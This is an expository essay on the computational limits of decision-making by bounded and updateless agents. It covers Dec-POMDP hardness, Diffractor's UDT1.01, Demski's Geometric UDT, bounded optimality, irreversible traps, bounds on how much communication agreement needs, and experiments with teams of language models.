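The best policy can be hard to find even when the environment has a short description, because a locally affine environment can encode the graph 3-colouring problem. A policy's colour for a vertex is the action it prescribes after a history that spells out the vertex's name. The environment shows the agent a random edge, then reports the colour the policy gives one end, then reports whether the other end has a different colour. The reward is 1 if it does. Each report depends on a single prescription, so every probability is affine. Some policy earns 1 for certain exactly when the graph is 3-colourable,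 so finding the best policy from the affine table is NP-hard. If the environment is described by a short program instead of a table, the same construction with tiles in place of colours makes the problem NEXP-hard.

### What the strong form rules out

The formula above can give values below 0 or above 1. Diffractor's weaker definition allows this because it is meant to cover approximations. Taking the derivative of any smooth environment at a default policy gives a locally affine environment that is accurate for small changes to the policy. For the strict bank, with always repaying as the default policy, the approximation is 1 − Σ(1 − p_k). If the agent instead repays with probability 0.8 in each situation, the approximation gives a loan probability of −1, while the true probability is 0.11.

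A strong locally affine environment has to produce real probabilities for every policy. With two actions and two observations, this limits the total effect of all the agent's decisions on any one observation:

Σ_k |m_h(k)| ≤ 1.

If one policy takes action 1 exactly where the coefficient is positive, and another does the opposite, their probabilities of observation 1 differ by this sum. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the sum can't exceed 1. The approximation to the strict bank has a sum of 10.

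Any strong locally affine environment of this kind behaves as if it looked up the agent's action in at most one randomly chosen situation before each observation. It therefore can't reward the agent in a single step for choosing differently in two situations, the way Dai's problem of the two copies does. But it can compare two choices over several steps if it reveals the first before looking up the second, as the colouring example does.

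### Influence measures and early commitments

The influence measure of a history h assigns the number |m_h(k)| to every history k. If that number is 0.03, switching the action at k changes the probability of what follows h by three percentage points.

Diffractor uses these measures to examine a standard worry about updateless decision theory, that an agent following the policy it preferred at the start might stay bound forever by commitments it made before it knew much. Suppose the agent initially gave history k a probability of μ(k). If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the ordinary consequences of its action at k can change the initial expected utility by at most μ(k). A prediction of that action may also have affected the first observation, and this effect can change the initial expected utility by at most |m_∅(k)|, where ∅ is the empty history. As a rule of thumb, whichever effect has the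 larger bound determines the agent's choice at k.

For example, after 20 fair coin tosses, each history has a probability of about one in a million. A predictor that checks one particular history with probability 0.01 before making its first move gives that history an influence ten thousand times larger than its probability. The agent should then satisfy the predictor in that history, even if doing so leads to a much worse outcome there. If the predictor instead picks one of the million histories at random, and acts on what it finds half the time, each history's influence is only half its probability.

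In a strong locally affine environment, the agent expects to defer to the start at most once. The expected number of deferrals is the sum of μ(k) over histories where μ(k) is below |m_∅(k)|. That sum is less than the total influence, which is at most 1. But in a history that the agent considered very improbable, it may defer at every step.

Diffractor suggests a condition that would rule this out too. For every finite history b, and along every infinite history, the average of |m_b(k)| / μ(k) over the first n steps should tend to zero as n grows. Any one early commitment would then control a vanishing share of the agent's decisions. Diffractor offers this as a property to aim for and doesn't claim to have proved that any algorithm has it.

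Even this condition allows a long series of separate commitments. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, describes a counterfactual mugging that repeats weekly after a single coin toss. After tails, the predictor asks for $100 every week forever. After heads, it pays $10,000 in each week in which the agent would have paid after tails. The calculation is the same every week, so an updateless agent never stops paying, although Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week. Each payment influences only one observation, in the same week after heads, so the environment is strong locally affine and meets Diffractor's condition.

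### The Surprise Game

An agent could choose each action separately if its expected utility were an affine function of its policy. Affine probabilities don't guarantee affine expected utility, as Diffractor shows with the Surprise Game. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, which earns 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The probability that the monster is prepared equals the agent's probability p of fighting.

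Both probabilities are affine. The agent takes the safe reward with probability 1 − p, and it wins a fight with probability 1 − p. But the expected utility multiplies the chance of a fight by the chance of winning it:

(1 − p) · 0.5 + p · (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16, or 0.5625.

A learner that estimates the value of each action separately misses this optimum. Bell and colleagues proved that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Fighting is worth 1 − p and the safe option is worth 0.5, so the only ratifiable policy has p = 1/2. That policy earns 0.5, the same as never fighting.

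A small change to the game makes choices in different situations interact. Suppose the agent sees a random label, 1 or 2, and the monster's readiness depends on what the agent would do under the other label. If the agent fights with probability p under label 1 and q under label 2, its expected utility is

0.5 + 0.25p + 0.25q − pq.

Fighting more often under label 1 helps only if q is below 1/4. The best policy is to fight under one label and never under the other, which earns 0.75. The environment is still strong locally affine, but the agent again has to coordinate its choices.

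### Settling for a local optimum

Diffractor responds by replacing the search for the best policy with gradient ascent. The agent starts from an estimate of its own policy, calculates whether slightly raising the probability of each action would increase expected utility, adjusts the policy in that direction and repeats. In the original Surprise Game, the slope is 0.5 − 2p, so the procedure leads to p = 1/4.

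This procedure can fail in the version with two labels. The slopes are 0.25 − q for p and 0.25 − p for q, so if both probabilities start at zero, they rise together and stop at 1/4, where the agent earns 0.5625 instead of 0.75. A slight difference between p and q would keep growing until the agent fought under only one label, but an agent that runs the same program under both labels may never produce that difference. In other problems, small differences don't help because the procedure has reached an agent-by-agent optimum, as when both robots go south.

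Diffractor argues that local optima may often be good enough, by analogy with neural networks, which gradient descent trains well even though their complicated loss functions aren't guaranteed to have a single optimum. Diffractor also expects gradient methods to do well because the space of policies has very many dimensions. Neither point is backed by a theorem or an experiment about policy-dependent environments. The analogy is also loose, because engineers can adjust a network's design and starting weights until training works, while an agent may not be able to change its environment.

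More dimensions can even narrow the range of starting points from which gradient ascent finds the better plan. Suppose a team earns 10 if everyone goes north, 6 if everyone goes south and nothing otherwise, and all its members start with the same probability of going north. Gradient ascent finds the better plan only if that probability is above 0.375 for a team of two, or above 0.496 for a team of 31.

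In experiments on related problems, local methods did well on the forgetful-agent problems but at first got stuck in the 100-step tiger problem.

Diffractor also describes a method that needs less computation, in which the agent calculates the slope once and takes the action it favours. The agent fights if it believes it fights less than a quarter of the time, and otherwise plays safe. If its beliefs about itself are accurate over time, they hover around 1/4, so it fights about a quarter of the time without using random numbers. But this works only if the monster can't predict the agent better than the agent predicts itself. A monster that could run the agent's calculation would be prepared for every fight, and the agent would earn 0.375 on average, less than if it had never fought.

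### An agent can't plan for the results of its own thinking

All of this assumes the agent already knows how its actions influence what it observes. In practice it has to work this out, and the results affect what it does. Diffractor therefore separates two kinds of observation. The agent can prepare for a plannable observation by writing an entry for it in its policy. An unplanned observation also affects the agent's actions, but the agent couldn't or didn't write an entry for it. The main examples are numbers the agent calculates while choosing a policy, such as the expected utility of an action.

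At some point the agent has to react to a result for which it has no plan, even if it adds those numbers to its policy as further observations. If it learned one yes/no result from a calculation along with each observation, it would have 341 histories at horizon 5 instead of 31, and 2^341 deterministic policies instead of 2^31. It would also need new calculations to choose among these policies, and it would have no plan for their results.

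There is also a good reason to wait for such results. Let f(x, y) be the payoff of action y when a calculation comes out as x. Then

max over y of E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max over y of f(x, y)],

so an agent that chooses after seeing x does at least as well on average as one that commits beforehand. This fails if the commitment itself changes the payoff. An opponent might be able to see a commitment the agent makes today but be unable to predict what it would choose tomorrow. It also fails if the agent can expect its later estimates to be wrong in a predictable way.

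Diffractor therefore proposes a modest standard: even if an agent doesn't find the best way to react to everything it calculates, it should do no worse than if it had ignored its calculations and committed to an action that depends only on plannable observations.

### What UDT1.01 is meant to do

UDT1.01 is Diffractor's attempt to meet this standard. At each plannable history, the agent runs an algorithm that picks an action based on the agent's current beliefs. Diffractor reports a proof that, whatever mixture of algorithms the agent currently uses at a history, slightly increasing the weight on UDT1.01 there is at least as good as slightly increasing the weight on any other algorithm.

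This claim covers small changes at one history, so it doesn't imply that the agent ends up with the best policy. When both probabilities are 1/4 in the Surprise Game with two labels, no small change at a single label affects expected utility. UDT1.01 then matches every rival algorithm, but the agent still earns 0.5625 instead of 0.75.

UDT1.01 weighs four kinds of effect, and for the first three it specifies whose beliefs the agent should use:

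- It judges effects on the future by the agent's current beliefs.
- It judges effects on something the agent has already observed by the beliefs the agent held just before that observation.
- It judges effects on branches the agent isn't in by its latest beliefs from before it knew which branch it would be in.
- It corrects for cases where the agent earlier expected its later self to misjudge, because an early commitment has effects that a later choice doesn't.

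In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails judges the loss of $10 by its current beliefs and the possible gain of $100 by its beliefs just before the toss. Current effects can still outweigh a commitment based on those earlier beliefs if far more turns out to be at stake than the agent expected when it made the commitment.

The agent may not need to know exactly how its actions influence other branches. Infra-Bayesianism has an update rule that keeps an agent's earlier and later choices consistent. The agent keeps the updated environment, the probability of reaching its current history, and the expected utility if it had not reached that history. Diffractor concludes that an agent could instead track only how each possible later action affects its present expected utility. That takes about |A| · |O|^n numbers, or 64 at horizon 5. This is still exponential in the horizon, and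 Diffractor knows no principled way to make it polynomial by grouping similar histories.

The result for UDT1.01 depends on assumptions that Diffractor calls "concerningly strong". One difficulty is that an agent still learning about its environment may hold different beliefs in different branches about how its actions affect other branches, so its choices can work against each other.

Diffractor had hoped to use a logical inductor to supply the beliefs. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. For example, it learns to assign a probability of about 10 percent to a distant digit of π being a 7. But UDT1.01 did not work when Diffractor plugged a logical inductor directly into it. A method for drawing beliefs about exponentially many situations from a logical inductor made progress on the problem but did not solve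 it.

Diffractor began publishing the work in March 2024 as a planned series of ten posts and promised the algorithm for the eighth. In December 2025 the series index listed only five. The series description still promised the algorithm in November 2026, but no sixth post seems to have appeared. Nobody else can check the main claim without the algorithm and the full list of assumptions.

### Deciding too early

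In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski had already questioned the goal of choosing a whole policy early. Under what Demski calls policy selection, an agent spends a short, fixed time choosing a policy and only then thinks further. It may choose a policy of waiting, but it has to do so using its earliest beliefs. Logical inductors give essentially no guarantee about beliefs after so little computation, so the agent may not recognize how poor those beliefs are.

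A second objection applies when several agents each try to commit first so that the others have to adapt. Each wants to understand how the others will react, but another agent may commit while it is working that out. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a whole policy is also harder than choosing one action, and the race leaves the agents less time to do it.

A Dec-POMDP planner avoids this race by writing every agent's policy from a single description of the problem. Agents built by different people may not share such a description, and Demski saw no reason why their early beliefs should match. Agents usually learn from repeated experience which of several equilibria they are in, but an agent that refuses to update can't learn this way. Demski still considered updatelessness sensible for ordinary uncertainty about the world, but not for uncertainty about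 the results of calculations.

In 2024, Demski added that an updateless agent with a broad range of initial hypotheses may never learn. Suppose it assigns probability one half to a world where lizards will reward it richly if its policy elsewhere is to update on everything it sees. The agent will then refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth, however much evidence it has that it isn't in the lizards' world.

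Demski considers two remedies. The agent can eventually ignore old links between branches, although its earlier self would have a reason to prevent this. Alternatively, the agent's initial beliefs can limit how strongly branches depend on one another, but this requires some reason to think the real world has such limits. Strong local affineness is a remedy of the second kind. It excludes lizards who pay one large reward only if the agent would refuse every mugging it might ever face, because they are like the strict bank. It allows lizards who pay separately for each refusal. Demski credits Diffractor with some progress on when an updateless agent can learn.

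### Letting hypotheses bargain

In 2023, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and SMK proposed open-minded updatelessness, a compromise in which the agent may revise its initial probabilities without fully updating on what it has observed. One of the three explained in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that these revisions would come from noticing new possibilities or from reflecting on how to choose initial probabilities.

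Demski made a concrete proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025). In its main example, an AI system initially gives equal probability to two hypotheses about human values. People want it to make either rainbows or puppies, and it will soon be able to observe which. Rainbows are worth 100 if people want them, and puppies are worth 90 if people want them. If only what happens in the actual world counts, learning which one people want and making it is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50.

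The answer changes if the system's utility under each hypothesis also counts what it would have made had the other hypothesis been true. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ · (100 + 100) = 100, while making whatever people want is still worth 95. An updateless system therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that people want puppies.

Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the system does what an agent that updates would do. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. In this example the fallback gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. No policy does better for both hypotheses, because each extra rainbow replaces a puppy, so the system makes what people want. This lowers its initial expected utility from 100 to 95, but the system never ignores a hypothesis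 that turns out to be true.

One commenter objected that if people care equally about both worlds under either hypothesis, always making rainbows is the right answer. Demski replied that the aim is to satisfy people's true values, whatever they are, not to maximize an average over guesses about them. Another commenter noticed that multiplying two losses gives a positive number, so the rule also has to exclude policies that score worse than the fallback under either hypothesis.

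Demski acknowledges a more serious weakness. If two hypotheses are exact opposites, whatever helps one hurts the other, so the product of gains can never be positive. The system then has no reason to make improvements that would benefit the remaining hypotheses. Demski expects such opposites to be common when machine learning generates the hypotheses.

*Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026), an overview that Demski last edited in May, lists the posts from 2023, 2024 and 2025 but nothing newer. Geometric UDT doesn't reduce the computation needed to find a policy either. With only one hypothesis, maximizing the gain over the fallback is the same as finding the ex ante optimal policy, so the problem is at least as hard as for UDT 1.1.

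## What do these limits mean for AI agents with limited computation?

An AI system is a program running on a physical computer, so the hardness theorems apply to it as they do to any other planner. No polynomial-time algorithm finds the best joint policy for every Dec-POMDP, so no AI system can do so in polynomial time, however capable it is.

The proof that P ≠ NEXP covers only programs that make no random choices, but many AI systems make random choices. Applying these limits to such systems also requires assuming that random choices don't let a computer solve every NEXP problem in polynomial time. Almost all theorists accept this assumption.

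The theorem also doesn't establish how large a problem must be before an AI system with a fixed budget of operations, such as 10^20, can't solve it.

Anyone who wants to prove that a team of AI agents will quickly find a nearly optimal joint policy has to assume something about the environment, for example that the agents' observations are informative and that the agents share them promptly. This is true however capable the agents are, because the theorem covers every algorithm.

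The theorems are about the worst case, so they don't show that AI agents coordinate badly on the problems they actually meet. They also don't show that people would coordinate better, since a human planner faces the same problems. Engineers can also change the problem. Two robots with reliable radios can share everything they see, which turns their Dec-POMDP into a POMDP.

Unlimited computing power would not prevent every loss. In the bit game, even the best pair of rules wins only three quarters of the time. A team can therefore do badly because its members lack information, because the best plan is too hard to find, or because the agents are not very good at the task.

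### The best program for a given machine

Suppose two robots have to choose a meeting place every day but don't have time to compute the ideal policy. Both receive the same new map and have ten seconds to choose, without talking to each other. Meeting at the depot is worth 0.6. Meeting at the best site on the map is worth 1, but finding it takes an hour. A quick rule finds a site worth 0.8 in five seconds. Going to different places is worth 0.

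Standard decision theory recommends the best site, which is no help to a robot with ten seconds. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging programs instead of actions. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and V(l, M, E) the expected utility when M runs program l in environments drawn from E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E).

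This definition accounts for the time spent thinking. A chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out loses the game, so it gets a low score. If the machine's memory is finite, a best program always exists. Russell and Subramanian's example is a computer with eight megabytes of memory, which can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them has the best expected result under tournament conditions, although nobody knows which.

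They also found bounded-optimal programs for some simple machines. If a machine chooses from a list of decision procedures and faces a known deadline, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest expected reward among those that finish in time.

The best pair of programs for the two robots runs the quick rule on both and earns 0.8. If robot 2 has a slower computer that needs twenty seconds for the quick rule, the best pair sends both robots to the depot. But the definition of bounded optimality covers one agent at a time. If robot 2 already goes to the depot every day, the bounded-optimal program for robot 1 goes there too, and the team stays at an agent-by-agent optimum worth 0.6.

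*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) reviews a related approach in which computation reduces the agent's utility. In its example, an agent gets a utility of 10 for correctly saying whether a number is prime and 1 for passing, but loses 10 if its program runs for more than about a million steps. A slow correct answer has a utility of 0, so an agent without a fast method should pass.

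The computer scientist Sanmay Das accepts bounded optimality as the right goal but points out that finding the best program is usually intractable too. Results on small controllers support this point, since finding the best randomized controller is NP-hard even for an agent that observes and remembers nothing. Das also objects that the designer has to specify which problems the agent is likely to face, and it isn't obvious how.

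### Testing every hypothesis that promises more

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set a standard that a program can meet without an intractable search. Their agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to satisfy two conditions:

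- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The total of reward minus promise over those tests must fall without limit.

In other words, the agent may ignore an attractive promise only if it has good evidence that the hypothesis doesn't keep its promises.

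An auction satisfies both conditions. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but small allowances eventually give them another chance. The agent needs more computing time than its hypotheses, but only by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes.

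Suppose the two robots run different programs of this kind, and both currently go to the depot. The hypothesis "use the quick rule" predicts a reward of 0.8, so robot 1 has to test it now and then. Robot 2 is usually at the depot on those days, so robot 1 usually earns nothing, 0.8 less than predicted. The same happens when robot 2 tests the rule. Both robots therefore have good reason to reject it, and they can go on earning about 0.6 indefinitely.

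If the robots are identical and see the same maps and rewards, they run every test on the same day. In each test, they meet at the quick rule's site and earn exactly the promised 0.8. Because the reward never falls short of the promise, coverage allows the robots to reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. Their estimates must therefore eventually stay at 0.8 or higher. They can't overestimate in the long run, so their average reward must also reach at least 0.8.

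Without this similarity, the guarantee is weak. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents can settle into play close to any pattern in which each earns more than it could guarantee on its own. Neither robot can guarantee more than zero, so the theorem allows a pair to meet at the depot on one day in a hundred and earn 0.006 on average.

The theory also covers environments that predict the agent's choices. In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box, because the predictor foresees its actual choice and taking one box reliably pays more. The value-based learners discussed earlier ended up taking both boxes, but their predictor knew only the probability of each choice.

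Bounded optimality is the stronger standard, but meeting it requires finding the best program. Bounded inductive rationality comes with a method for constructing agents that meet it, but it guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, and its agents maximize only the reward of the current decision.

### When a mistake can't be undone

An agent can test every promising hypothesis only if it survives the tests. If one of the sites on the map is a ravine, a single test may destroy the robot. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, calls such irreversible mistakes traps. She asked whether an agent can plan around them in a reasonable amount of time.

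Kosoy considers an agent with an explicit list of possible worlds, each an MDP with a known probability. The Bayes-optimal policy earns the most reward on average over the list. If there are no traps, a polynomial-time method called posterior sampling does almost as well in the long run. It picks a world at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then updates the beliefs. But an agent that keeps experimenting like this will almost certainly fall into a trap eventually. Kosoy asks whether another polynomial-time method can avoid this problem.

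Kosoy was told that the problem is NP-hard, even if nothing in the worlds is random. With N possible worlds, even finding a policy within a margin proportional to 1/N of the best one is NP-hard.

A construction based on 3-SAT shows why. Given a formula with N clauses, it creates one equally likely world for each clause. The agent sets the variables to true or false one at a time. In world i, it reaches a safe state as soon as one of its choices satisfies clause i, and it then receives a reward of 1 per step forever. If it sets all the variables without satisfying that clause, it enters a trap state that gives no reward.

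Until one of these things happens, every world looks the same, so a deterministic policy is an assignment of the variables. Its long-run average reward is the fraction of the N clauses that the assignment satisfies. The best policy earns 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1 − 1/N if it isn't. The PCP theorem widens this gap to a constant, so allowing a small fixed error doesn't make the problem easy.

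The problem would be trivial if the agent could start again after failing. It could set every variable to true on its first attempt and every variable to false on its second, and one of the two would satisfy the clause.

Kosoy suggests starting the agent from a baseline policy known to be safe, perhaps one learned by imitating people. This again relies on outside knowledge about the environment.

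### How much communication agreement requires

The agents in a Dec-POMDP share a reward and a description of the problem, but people and AI systems may share neither. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how many messages N agents must exchange to agree on M objectives.

Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every state of its task, and a task has at most D states. The agents may start with different probabilities for the states, and each has some private information. They are perfect Bayesian reasoners with unlimited computing power, and they report their expectations honestly. Each agent knows which states every other agent can tell apart. The agents agree if, for every objective and every pair of agents, the pair's expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

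Nayebi proves that the number of messages they need is at most proportional to

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε² δ²).

For two agents and one objective, this reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²). D can be enormous, since a state described by 40 yes/no facts has about a trillion possible values. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents who start with the same probabilities need a number of messages proportional to only 1/(δε²), however large D is. In Nayebi's method, the term with D comes from first bringing the agents to a common set of probabilities.

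These are upper bounds. Nayebi also states a lower bound: for some objectives, every method needs a number of bits at least proportional to M · N² · log(1/ε). In the proof in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), each agent has a private number and the objective is the sum of these numbers. The proof shows that two agents can't agree unless enough bits pass between them, then adds up this requirement over all pairs.

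The last step counts the same message more than once. Suppose 100 agents each have a number between 0 and 1/2, and ε is 0.01. They can send their numbers to one agent, who adds them up and sends back the total. With 14 bits per message, this takes about 2,800 bits. Adding up the requirement over all 4,950 pairs, with δ = 0.1, gives about 27,000 bits. The argument therefore supports a bound that grows in proportion to N, not N².

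This problem doesn't affect the dependence on M, because each objective has its own set of private numbers. The resources required grow in proportion to M, so a thousand objectives require about a thousand times as much as one. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. That would be true if human values consisted of exponentially many separate objectives, but the theorem doesn't establish that they do.

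Nayebi analyses a method in which agents with limited computing power estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. Its guaranteed running time is exponential in D. Even for two agents with the same initial probabilities, one objective and very loose requirements (ε = δ = 1/2), the bound is about 10^(10^13) steps. This is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't show that agreement is infeasible for real agents.

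Nayebi's lower bound for sampling methods implies that if two agents' beliefs differ only about an event with a very small probability ν, they need about 1/ν samples to find the difference. Agents that learn from samples can therefore easily miss a disagreement about a rare disaster.

These bounds concern how agents come to agree about the value of an outcome. None of them depends on the NEXP-completeness of Dec-POMDPs, and a team that agrees completely may still have an intractable planning problem.

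### Experiments with teams of language models

Researchers have begun to train language models to work in teams, treating the task as a Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one formulation, in which an agent's observation is its prompt, its action is its complete response, the horizon is the number of turns, and all the agents share one reward. The training method MAGRPO uses this formulation. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and adjusts each model according to how far the team's reward was above or below the group's average. *History Matters* (2026) reports that training on this shared reward improved collaboration in writing and coding tasks.

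The hardness theorems apply to decentralized planning problems in the worst case, but gradient-based training isn't designed to find the best joint policy. It can stop at a poor local optimum.

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) tested whether language models can combine information that is split between them. They used artificial tasks whose correct predictions could be calculated exactly. The main models were two versions of Qwen3.5, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, both small by current standards. They ran each model call once, with no random variation.

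In one task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered, another knew what the shop had delivered, and they had to decide whether the two matched. When the agents shared only their estimates of the probability of a match, the best way of combining those estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When they forwarded the facts themselves, they got all 60 right.

The Qwen models' estimates were exactly correct, so better reasoning would not have helped. If two types of connector are equally likely, an agent whose only information is the type the customer ordered should estimate the probability of a match at one half, whichever type that is, so its estimate doesn't reveal which type was ordered.

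In a second task, one agent had an error code and the other had a manual listing a yes/no decision for each of 16 or 64 codes. The agents could deliver at most 64 tokens of messages in total.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The agent with the manual sends as many entries as fit | 74 of 100 |
| The agent with the code sends it first, then receives one entry | 100 of 100 |
| The agent with the manual sends the whole table in a compact code | 50 of 50 |

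The first two results are the same for both Qwen models, but Chu and Shen tested the compact code only on the larger model, with a smaller sample. Asking first helped only when the agents wrote out the entries in a wasteful format.

When the manual grew to 1,024 entries, the compact code still delivered the whole table to the larger Qwen model, but the model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when Chu and Shen gave it eight times as many tokens for reasoning. A third model, Gemma-4-E4B, failed to ask in 32 of 50 exchanges, leaving out the error code.

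The 44 out of 60 result reflects an information limit that would apply to any agents, however capable. The mistakes with the large table and the missing error codes reflect the skill of particular models. Neither result is evidence about NEXP-hardness, because a good joint plan for these tasks is easy to write down.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. The members worked independently, reported to a coordinator, talked directly to one another, or both reported to a coordinator and talked to one another. The study covered 260 combinations of model, structure and task, with six sets of tasks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every structure had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

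| Task | Change relative to a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web browsing, with direct communication | +9.2% |
| Step-by-step planning in a game, all four kinds of team | −39% to −70% |

Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. Errors also spread more when nobody checked the members' work. By the study's measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. A statistical model based on these patterns correctly predicted the best structure for 87 percent of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37 percent of the variation in scores.

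The losses on the planning game don't illustrate the hardness theorems, because the researchers divided up work that one agent could do alone, whereas in a Dec-POMDP the environment gives the agents different information. If one member could use the whole budget, the best team plan would be at least as good as the best single-agent plan, since the other members could stay idle. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the loss to splitting a fixed budget and to the effort of coordinating, so the result concerns how engineers should organize current models.

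### Agents that reason from their similarity

Each copy of a language model can use itself as evidence about the other copies, an advantage that most human teams lack. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that do this. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own actions as free choices, whereas an embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about a universe that includes itself, so it also predicts its own actions. What it learns about its own behaviour can then change how it expects similar agents to behave.

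One example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. Each copy does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An ordinary game-theoretic agent defects. An embedded agent uses the reasoning of evidential decision theory. It expects its copy to reach the same decision, so it compares "both cooperate" with "both defect" and cooperates.

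Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents eventually come close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. The proof requires that the true universe, including all the agents in it, is among the possibilities each agent considers. The researchers construct an idealized agent that satisfies this condition, but no computer can exactly calculate its prior, which covers all computable universes. The paper doesn't test whether current language models reason this way.

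Two identical robots that reasoned like this could move from the depot to the quick rule's site without trial and error, because each would expect the other to make the same move. Similarity is less useful when agents need to act differently. In Wei Dai's problem of the two labelled copies, for example, each copy has to work out which of two equally good divisions of labour the other will choose.

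Similarity between agents doesn't make the planning problem easier either. The hardness theorems hold even when one planner writes every agent's policy, so that the agents can know exactly how their partners will behave. In the colouring game, two perfect copies can be certain that they are using the same colouring and still be unable to find one that works.
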